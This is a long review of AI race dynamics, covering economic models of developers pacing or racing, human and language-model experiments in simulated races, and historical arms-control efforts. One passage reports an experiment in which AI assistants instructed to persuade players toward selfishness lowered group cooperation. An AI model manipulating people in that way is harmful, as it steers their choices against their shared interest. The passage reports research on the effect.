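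## Models in which rivals watch and answer each other

A developer that expects its rival to notice and react to what it does has a reason for restraint that is missing when both choose only once. If it speeds up, its rival will too, which puts both in more danger without putting either ahead. The economists Fudenberg and Koh work out when this expectation is enough to make two profit-seeking firms hold back without government help.

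### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each of two firms chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either is above it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) depends on how far the leading firm is above the threshold, so it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

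A firm's profits grow at a rate *a* when it races and shrink at a rate *b* when its rival does, so if both race, their profits grow at *a* − *b*. If both instead pace themselves along the threshold, their profits grow at only *g*(*a* − *b*), but they run no risk. Let *r* be the rate at which firms discount future profits, and suppose for simplicity that the hazard above the threshold is a constant *h*. Starting level at the threshold, each firm's future is worth this many years of its current profits:

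pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*))

racing: 1/(*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *h*)

Pacing is worth more if

*h* > (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*)

In other words, the danger that the firms avoid has to be greater than the growth they give up.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, converted to years, has *a* at 20%, *b* at 10%, *r* at 30% and *g* at 0.5. Pacing is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05), or 4 years of current profits. Racing, with a hazard of 9% a year, is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10 + 0.09), or about 3.4 years. If one firm starts to race, the other sees it immediately and races too, so the first firm swaps 4 years of profits for 3.4. Neither firm wants to race first, so both keep pacing without outside enforcement.

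### Low, intermediate and high risk

In this example, the firms cannot sustain pacing if the hazard is below 5% a year, because each would do better by racing no matter what the other did. Between 5% and 10%, pacing and endless racing are both equilibria. Above 10%, pacing is still an equilibrium but endless racing is not.

The upper limit is (1 − *g*) × *a*. It comes from asking what a leading firm should do if its rival will race regardless. While the leader stays at the threshold, it avoids the hazard but loses half of its 20% growth, or 10 percentage points. If the hazard is 9%, the lost growth outweighs the benefit. Suppose the leader is at the threshold and its rival needs two years to catch up. The leader's future is worth 3.45 years of profits if it races at once, and 3.40 if it paces until the rival catches up and then races. So it races, although both firms would prefer to pace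 for ever. If the hazard is 11%, the leader gains by holding back for a time even though its rival never does.

Between the two limits, what the firms do depends on what they expect of each other. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, here arising between companies that care only about profit.

The firms can also get so far ahead of safety that pausing is no longer worthwhile. Suppose both are already above the threshold and level with each other. They could pause until safety caught up, but during the pause their profits would stop growing and the 9% hazard would continue. With these numbers, pausing is better than racing only if the wait is shorter than about 15 months. If the wait would be longer, the firms will keep racing, even if they would have paced had they started at the threshold.

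Successful cooperation does not always mean safety either. Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing, if a firm's profits grow fast enough during its own turn. Everyone else then bears a risk that pacing would have avoided.

### Hidden capabilities

AI companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice right away that a company has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh add to their model a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it, and rivals first see the capability when it is deployed. A firm can then race for the length of the lag while its rival is still pacing. The rival can never catch up, because both have the same top speed.

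Their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing still holds. With the same growth and discount rates as before, the limits are:

| Hazard per year above the threshold | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | any lag |

Secrecy therefore does the most harm when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could gain by committing to reveal its internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR. This works only if rivals learn what the evaluator finds, so METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic would only partly shorten the lag. The model treats a hidden system as harmless until the firm deploys it, so it leaves out accidents during testing.

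*Racing to the Precipice* finds that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, but each team in its model chooses only once, so none can respond to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what a rival is doing while they can still respond, which takes away the advantage of cheating. Information about rivals is therefore more likely to help early in a race, when developers have many moves left, than just before someone wins.

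Detection has to be fast as well as accurate. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can never restart once they stop. The danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends when both firms stop. If each sees immediately that the other has stopped, both eventually stop, provided that the danger at some point outweighs the profit from going further. If they find out too slowly, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stopped first would fall behind, and the danger would continue until its rival found out.

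They then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops, in a setting where two rational firms would both be better off stopping. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is intermediate, they may either stop at once or race forever. If trust is high, endless racing between rational firms becomes very unlikely. Somewhat faster detection can make matters worse at intermediate trust, because each firm would rather stop second and loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

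### If the rival will deploy anyway

A much bleaker conclusion comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where fear of being overtaken leads developers to deploy AGI at an expected loss. Suppose an AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, is worth 40 to whoever deploys it first, and costs 10 to deploy. A disaster would cost each of two developers 200. The developer that goes first expects

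0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −18

If the developer waits, its rival deploys an equally dangerous system and takes the whole prize. Waiting is then worth −0.2 × 200, or −40, so the developer deploys first.

The expected cost of disaster is 40 on both sides of this comparison, so it cancels out. With these numbers, a developer deploys any AGI worth more than 12.5, even though it expects to lose money if the AGI is worth less than 62.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of disaster raises the upper value to 112.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged.

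The result depends on the assumption that waiting does nothing to prevent the disaster. If the rival would wait too, waiting would be worth 0, and no developer would choose −18 instead. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way, so a developer should take its rival's acceleration for granted. That may be right in the last days before deployment, if a rival has a finished system and is sure to use it. The argument is much less convincing for the preceding years, when developers can still respond to each other.

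A developer's confidence in its own care makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%. Going first then appears to lower the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 20 if a disaster means a loss of 200. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the developer would go first even if the AGI itself were worth nothing to it. Tan calls this perceived benefit the "saviour premium", and it is the careful developer's argument for staying at the front. The premium grows with the severity of the disaster, so the developers most afraid of a catastrophe can have the strongest motive to hurry.

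Tan also expects monitoring to calm a race at first, as long as developers can see that their rivals are far from AGI. Near the end of the race, a developer that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that governments could have a selfish reason to stop developing superintelligence. In its model, two states choose only once, so neither can punish the other later. But unlike Tan's developers, a state that pauses makes disaster less likely, because pausing removes all risk from its own AI.

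A safe victory is worth 1 to a state. If the winner takes everything, defeat is worth 0. Disaster is worth −*C*, and *C* can be greater than 1. When *C* is 2, the step down from defeat to disaster is twice as large as the step from defeat up to victory. The formulas in the paper give these thresholds for two equally capable states, if racing carries a 15% risk:

| Kind of race | Both can agree to pause if *C* is above | Each pauses even if the other races if *C* is above |
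|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little luck | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more luck | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser still gets 0.3, little luck | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause. These three regions are much the same as those in Fudenberg and Koh's model, although the game is quite different. A government that thinks defeat would be almost as bad as extinction has a *C* close to zero and will race in all three cases.

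A fourth possibility appears when one state is clearly ahead. In the first kind of race, suppose its lead is slightly larger than the head start its rival could gain by racing. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the rival races in the hope of overtaking it. A moratorium would then fail because of the rival, even though the leader wanted it, so a leader that wants a pause may have to offer its rival something in return for pausing.

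### What makes companies go too fast?

Gan tries to quantify why three competing companies go faster than they would under a common rule. In the main scenario, a company accepts another month of delay only if it multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.09, for example from 25% to 27%. Under a common rule, the companies would accept the month if it multiplied that chance by 1.0025.

A common rule would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, and the difference has two main causes. A catastrophe would destroy all three companies, but each considers only its own loss. The companies are also competing for commercial leadership, and a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. Removing this contest alone would cut the risk to 12%. Making each company count all the danger from its own research, but leaving the contest in place, would cut it to 33%. Impatience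 for future profits explains very little of the difference, since it affects the companies under either arrangement.

These effects interact. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every reason for hurrying, including the prize. The contest therefore accounts for 91% of the excess risk if it is removed first, and 39% if it is removed after the failure to count other companies' losses, with an average of 65%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the failure to count other companies' losses becomes the larger cause.

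The scenario assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on making AI more capable. Gan chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so, rather than observing it in a market. The result shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain that behaviour. If something else explains it, such as a belief that the danger is small, the contest matters less.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Suppose such audits made every company raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%. The companies would respond by raising the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk would still fall from 75% to about 54%, but a common rule with the same safety share would cut it to 4%.

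Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. This conclusion is almost inevitable in Gan's model, because companies choose their speed once and cannot react to what an audit reveals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, audits could make pacing possible if rivals learned the results quickly. But the accord does not require companies to publish the results, as Gan points out, so any such benefit would depend on what they chose to share.

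### Making restraint more likely

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety helps because firms give up less growth by staying at the threshold. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the earlier example, the two limits fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%. Endless racing is then no longer an equilibrium at a 9% hazard.

But safety work can also backfire if it makes racing less dangerous without raising the threshold faster. Suppose *g* is 0.5 and safety work cuts the hazard from 6% to 4% a year. The firms could have paced without any risk at 6%, but at 4% they will race, with a 55% chance of disaster over 20 years. Gan finds a milder version of this effect. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk at an unchanged speed would fall from 75% to 63%, but the companies would speed up and raise it to 66%.

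Some safety research also makes AI more capable. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) extends Tan's model by adding a body that arranges deals between developers to share data and computing power, and spends its fees on alignment research. This can eventually close the suicide region, but only if the research does little to advance capabilities. Otherwise, expanding the scheme may speed up the race.

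Shrinking the prize for finishing first is a more dependable remedy because it directly weakens the motive to hurry. In a numerical example from *Racing to Ruin*, two firms competing for market share can end up stopping together only after running a 78% risk of disaster. If they always split the market evenly, they would stop after running a 22% risk. Competition for the market therefore accounts for much of the danger, but even without it, firms that care only about profits accept a risk that few other people would.

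In Tan's example, giving the loser 44% of the prize would be enough to stop developers from deploying before deployment was worthwhile for the two of them jointly. Tan also considers making the first developer post collateral, which it would lose if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. The same effect would require collateral of twice the loss that a disaster would cause one developer, or 400 for an AGI worth 40. Tan accepts that nobody could post enough to cover a global catastrophe, and recommends collateral mainly against disasters that people would survive. Sharing the prize looks more practical, though it still depends on the winner keeping its promise.

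The models disagree most about whether it helps to convince developers that the risk is real. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard makes pacing easier to sustain, and in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* a higher cost of disaster makes a pause more attractive. In Tan's model, convincing developers of the risk makes no difference, or encourages them to race if they think they are unusually careful. Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race. Developers who fear a disaster will hold back only if they believe that doing so makes it less likely. Warnings are therefore more useful when they come with evidence that rivals would also slow down.

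*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that states are taking the danger more seriously. It cites a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. These are fair evidence of growing concern, but in the model, the harm from a disaster matters only relative to the value of winning. More capable AI could persuade governments that both are greater, leaving them no more willing to pause than before.

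### What the models cannot settle

None of these models can show how large the risk is. Gan took the 75% from a forecasting group's scenario, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* bases its 15% on its interpretation of expert surveys. Fudenberg and Koh's limits of 5% and 10% follow from invented growth rates. To apply these limits to real companies, someone would have to measure how fast safety is advancing and determine which systems are already beyond the threshold. Two developers could sincerely disagree about both, and each might then think the other had broken the understanding between them.

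The models also cannot show whether real executives act like the players in them. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* care about a catastrophe only because it would end their profits. Real executives would die in the worst cases, which should make them more cautious. Fudenberg and Koh also note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted losses to society. But executives may be overconfident or afraid of their investors, and may not believe that a rival would respond. Government officials also face elections and rivals at home, so a state may not behave like a single player.

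## Experiments with people and language models in simulated races

Experiments can test whether people in a race respond to risk and to each other as the models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them to play two companies racing to develop a technology.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more game money that round, with 2.4 units to Safe's 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 units to Safe's 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. After each round, the players saw what their rival had done and who was ahead. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

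Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner, unlike the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

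The table shows what players would earn on average, in game units, if they made the same choice in every round.

| Player's choice and rival's choice | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With a 10% maximum, Unsafe is the better choice. With the higher maximums, two players do much better if both stay safe, but a player whose rival is always unsafe does better by being unsafe too, as in the trust dilemma.

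### What people did

The data supported neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses. They expected people to be more careful with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, but people chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a sure 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70, but the gamble they picked did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

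Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a 10% maximum later, and people in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This counts in favour of a revised version of their model, which had predicted a clearer difference at low risk. But they ran the groups at different times, with different mixes of people. South Africans made up about 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The difference in how often the groups chose Unsafe is not statistically significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

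Fernández Domingos and Han explored what else might explain the choices, using main regressions that cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The clearest pattern is that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. For someone whose own last move was Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 80% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (a log-odds coefficient of about 0.6). An increase of that size would turn a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe into about 65%.

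People who chose Unsafe in the first round also had about 24% higher odds of choosing it in later rounds, though this difference was not statistically significant in the fullest model.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind was associated with about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, is 0.048, barely under the usual limit of 0.05. It rises to 0.113 if the statistical model leaves out first moves. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with players who were ahead somewhat more likely to choose it again. This may be because repeatedly choosing Unsafe puts players ahead.

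These patterns deserve less weight than preregistered results because they come from exploring the data, not from testing a question fixed in advance. Researchers who explore can try many comparisons and pick the ones that come out well, and about one in twenty will pass the usual test even if there is no real effect. The result on falling behind could easily be one of these. The result on copying has a p-value of about 0.002, so chance is a much less likely explanation.

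But the result on copying does not establish cause either. A habitually reckless player might provoke a rival into choosing Unsafe and then choose it again out of habit, which would look like copying. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance to use a type of regression that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. With that type, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and the p-value rises to 0.057. Still, copying is common in experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which makes it easier to believe here.

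### How much carries over to AI developers

Every player in this experiment had a rival and played for a prize of the same size. Without a group that played alone or for a smaller prize, the results can't show how much of the recklessness came from competition. The unsafe option also paid more in every round, so some people might have chosen it even without a race.

The danger also differed from that of AI. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, losing was unrealistically safe, so someone far behind could choose Unsafe without risk unless they caught up. A reckless winner also harmed nobody else. If a setback had cost both players their earnings, people might have been more considerate, or taken more risks because the other player would share the loss.

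People may gamble more freely with £2 than a board of directors would with a company, but a company also has investors who may push it to hurry. The players could not talk to each other or make agreements, which rules out most of the remedies proposed for AI. So we can't use the 56% to estimate how often AI developers will cut corners. The tendency to act recklessly when others do is more likely to carry over to developers, because people show it in games with quite different rules.

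### Cooperation under a shared threat

In another family of experiments, a whole group loses together. Researchers designed most of them with climate change in mind. In the original version, six people each received €40 and chose in each of ten rounds whether to put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it did not, they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing it all. Most groups fell short, and even when the risk was 90% only about half succeeded, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2017). Yet at that risk, people who shared the cost equally would each have kept €20, compared with an average of €4 if nobody paid anything.

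Groups did much better when they could make pledges and knew exactly how much they had to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips, of which the first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest €1 each. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and made a non-binding pledge. If the group contributed too few chips, everyone in it lost about €15. Half of the groups knew that they needed 150 chips. The others knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely.

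| | Threshold known | Threshold uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that avoided catastrophe | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Average number of chips contributed | 151 to 156 | 77 to 80 |
| People who gave at least what they had pledged | 98% | 18% to 25% |

The incentives explain most of this. With a known threshold of 150, a student who expects the others to contribute 15 chips each can prevent a €15 loss by spending €6. With an uncertain threshold, each chip between the 100th and the 200th lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to each member of the group, and every chip also pays each member 5 cents. A buyer therefore pays €1 for a chip that is worth 20 cents to them, even though it is worth €2 to the group. Groups facing an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets than the other groups, then contributed less than half of what they had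 proposed.

All ten groups avoided catastrophe when students knew the threshold but knew only that a catastrophe would cost them between €10 and €20. Two other groups that knew the threshold failed, and in each, one person gave far less than they had pledged.

This is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of it. But narrowing the uncertainty could help. A later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that behaviour changed sharply around the point where theory predicts that uncertainty becomes too great for cooperation. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* found that even an uncertain threshold led to more cooperation than no threshold. In *On the provision of public goods with probabilistic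 and ambiguous thresholds*, groups did worst when they did not know how likely each possible threshold was, and early, credible commitments helped.

Developers could agree on a definite limit, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model, but a developer might think it could safely exceed that limit. The students who cooperated knew that missing their threshold meant disaster. These games also offered no prize for getting ahead of the others, so they probably make cooperation look easier than it would be in a race. AI developers do not know how long their race will last, and that may matter too. *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020) links uncertainty about when a game will end to more copying within groups.

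Role-playing games come closer to real organisations because players act as political leaders or heads of AI companies and can negotiate. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), all players often needed to cooperate on safety to reach a good outcome. They found it easier to agree if they started early or recognised a common threat. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) stresses how hard cooperation was, and describes races between companies that led them to ignore or minimise safety. These findings are the organisers' observations of scenarios they designed themselves, so they are more useful for generating ideas than for estimating how often agreements succeed.

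### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play Fernández Domingos and Han's race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%, and people averaged 56%.

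Each model also played much more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to group players by their moves and positions in those five rounds, and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into just two. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but about half of its games matched none of the patterns.

Claude Opus 5 played differently from people, and its choices fit the payoffs better. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when the risk was high. The language models also differed in how they responded to rivals. Pham and colleagues built statistical models to predict each player's next move from five facts about the race. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano.

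They also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time as the number of players rose, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as rivals were added. But the payoffs and the length of the prompt also changed with the number of players, so the effect of extra rivals alone is unknown.

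In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt gave it a risk-loving character, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect the order reversed because a model that often chooses Unsafe ends up in the lead more often.

Changing such instructions from the most cautious character to the most risk-loving one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game, because Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on a small model outside the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time.

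### When AI gives the advice

These results matter if executives or officials ask AI whether to slow down. The choice of model, or one sentence in its instructions, could change the recommendation. Developers that consulted copies of the same model might also share its mistakes.

A model that favours cooperation may still be a poor adviser. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games with five models, using the six-player game with a target of 120. Four of the models gave about an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also gave when the risk was zero and giving could only cost them money. Several could work out which choice paid better at a given risk, but hardly changed what they gave. When their partners never contributed and the group was bound to fail, every model still gave something, although the sensible choice was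 to give nothing. Such an adviser might recommend restraint long after a rival had abandoned an agreement.

Competition between models could also change which advice people hear. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that if agents copy whichever strategy earns most, large groups will tend towards poor outcomes. Huynh and colleagues found that this kind of selection favoured the least generous model within a single group of six. But in a larger simulated population that kept forming new groups of six, selection favoured a model that gave exactly its fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high.

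People follow an AI's advice on whether to cooperate, at least when little is at stake. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,283 people to play five rounds of a shared-disaster game, mostly in groups of five. Each player received ten tokens a round, and the group had to contribute an average of six each or face an 80% chance of losing that round's earnings. Without AI, groups reached the target in 3.75 of the five rounds on average. With an AI assistant that encouraged cooperation, they reached it in 4.2 to 4.3 rounds, but most of the effect faded after the first round. With an assistant that encouraged selfishness, they reached it in 2.5 rounds, or 2.0 if it tailored its arguments to each player, and this effect lasted throughout the game.

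Part of this difference may come from the size of the changes the assistants suggested. The selfish one typically suggested giving two or three fewer tokens, and the cooperative one suggested giving one more. Møller and colleagues had instructed both assistants to persuade the players, who could decide after 30 seconds of conversation. A government deciding whether to pause AI development would have longer to think and could ask other advisers, but some of them might use the same model.

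## Past technology races and arms agreements

Players in these experiments risked a few pounds or a score. The physicists who first saw how to build an atomic bomb feared that Hitler would get one first. Some tried to hold back the research before they joined the race.

### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In early 1939, soon after scientists discovered that uranium nuclei could split, he asked physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject (Weart, 1976, *Scientists with a secret*). The sensitive figure was the number of neutrons each split nucleus released, because a chain reaction needs more than one.

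Szilard and his friends proposed that journals delay printing physicists' papers but record the date they received each one, so that researchers would still get credit for making a discovery first. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Enrico Fermi, whose first response had been "Nuts!", reluctantly agreed to delay his own paper. A group in Washington promised to withhold future results, and leading British physicists offered their support.

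Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the pact against publishing. They found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to an agreement promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. If others published first, the team might lose the credit, and with it the money for research on nuclear power. A mistaken press report also suggested that Americans had already announced the same result. In April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

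A similar plan succeeded in 1940, as German troops were overrunning France. American journals sent papers on fission to a committee of physicists, who withheld the sensitive ones without government involvement. By then Fermi had agreed to keep secret his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German physicists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but they never got enough of it.

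The physicists who kept their work secret in 1940 agreed about the danger and had a common enemy. Their secrecy helped their own side win a race, so it is weaker evidence that rivals can agree not to race.

### Racing against a rival that had dropped out

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the atomic laboratory in Chicago, warned that the Germans might be "dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that Compton had no intelligence about the Germans' work and assumed they knew what the Americans knew. The same month, Hitler decided against a crash programme. His advisers thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022).

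By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany was making no meaningful progress towards an atomic bomb. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the American project, replied that he could not accept this while reports of German uranium supplies remained unexplained. In February 1944 the secretary of war told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with Germany, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November an Allied scientific mission in Europe found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory once this became clear. In August 1945, American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Japan, which had no serious bomb programme.

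Groves had a point, since failing to find a secret project does not prove that there isn't one. But Wellerstein adds that the uncertainty was also convenient for Groves, because the possibility of a German bomb could justify almost anything. By 1944 the Manhattan Project had a second purpose, the war against Japan, so certainty that Germany was not building a bomb might not have stopped it.

Americans made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when experts believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. A 1961 intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had about 40. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article warns that countries could misjudge their rivals' progress in AI even more easily, because software is hard to verify and progress is easy to fake. It recommends collecting better intelligence, but the German case suggests that governments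 also need to decide in advance what evidence would make them slow down.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on atomic weapons. A committee set up by the State Department had proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear plants, because its advisers thought inspecting national plants would not be enough. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan at the United Nations, made it tougher by adding that no country could veto the punishment of violators and that the process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources.

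The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy all their atomic bombs within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* why the order was hard to settle. The Americans could have learned Soviet secrets under Baruch's plan and then withdrawn, having given up very little. The Soviet plan would have required them to disarm before they had much assurance that nobody else was building a bomb.

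Inspection was a problem at every stage, because any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have opened Soviet territory to foreigners, which Stalin saw as a basic threat. Trust also fell as the two countries quarrelled over Eastern Europe and Iran and the West discovered Soviet spies in the atomic project. Both kept working on bombs during the talks. In December 1946 the plan won ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

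Secrecy confused even the side that was ahead. In January 1946, American military planners assumed they had 196 atomic bombs when they had about seven. Baruch also spent much of his effort trying to remove the veto on punishing violators, although other countries could have gone to war with a violator whatever the United Nations decided.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan, because Stalin was committed to having his own bomb and many American officials did not want to give theirs up. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. We therefore can't tell from this case whether solving the problem of inspection alone, or of sequence alone, would have been enough.

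### The Biological Weapons Convention

The countries that negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention avoided a dispute over inspections by leaving them out of the treaty. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Britain then drafted a treaty with on-site verification and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). Governments signed the treaty in April 1972.

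A few months earlier, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme. It eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, many of them nominally civilian, and could have produced thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. In 1989 the director of one of its laboratories defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as 15 times in little over a year to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, but Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it did.

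The Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did, in which case they faced no trust dilemma. They continued their programme for decades even though their spies never located an American one. They may still have suspected that one existed, since an American double agent had fed them false reports of secret work until 1971, but Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that these reports did not affect the decision.

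The convention still has no way to verify compliance, as the UN secretary-general noted in December 2026 (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

### Agreements between enemies

In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could agree on this without sharing an idea of a good society, because fallout from the tests frightened people in all three countries and each side could detect it without entering the other's territory.

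Underground nuclear tests were hard to tell apart from earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and Nikita Khrushchev would allow no more than three, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Countries then had little to gain from cheating, because they could legally test most designs underground. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did not resume testing in the atmosphere, but they carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and their arsenals kept growing.

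In 1987 Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan accepted far more intrusive checks. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, their countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. Each country also stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in the other. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

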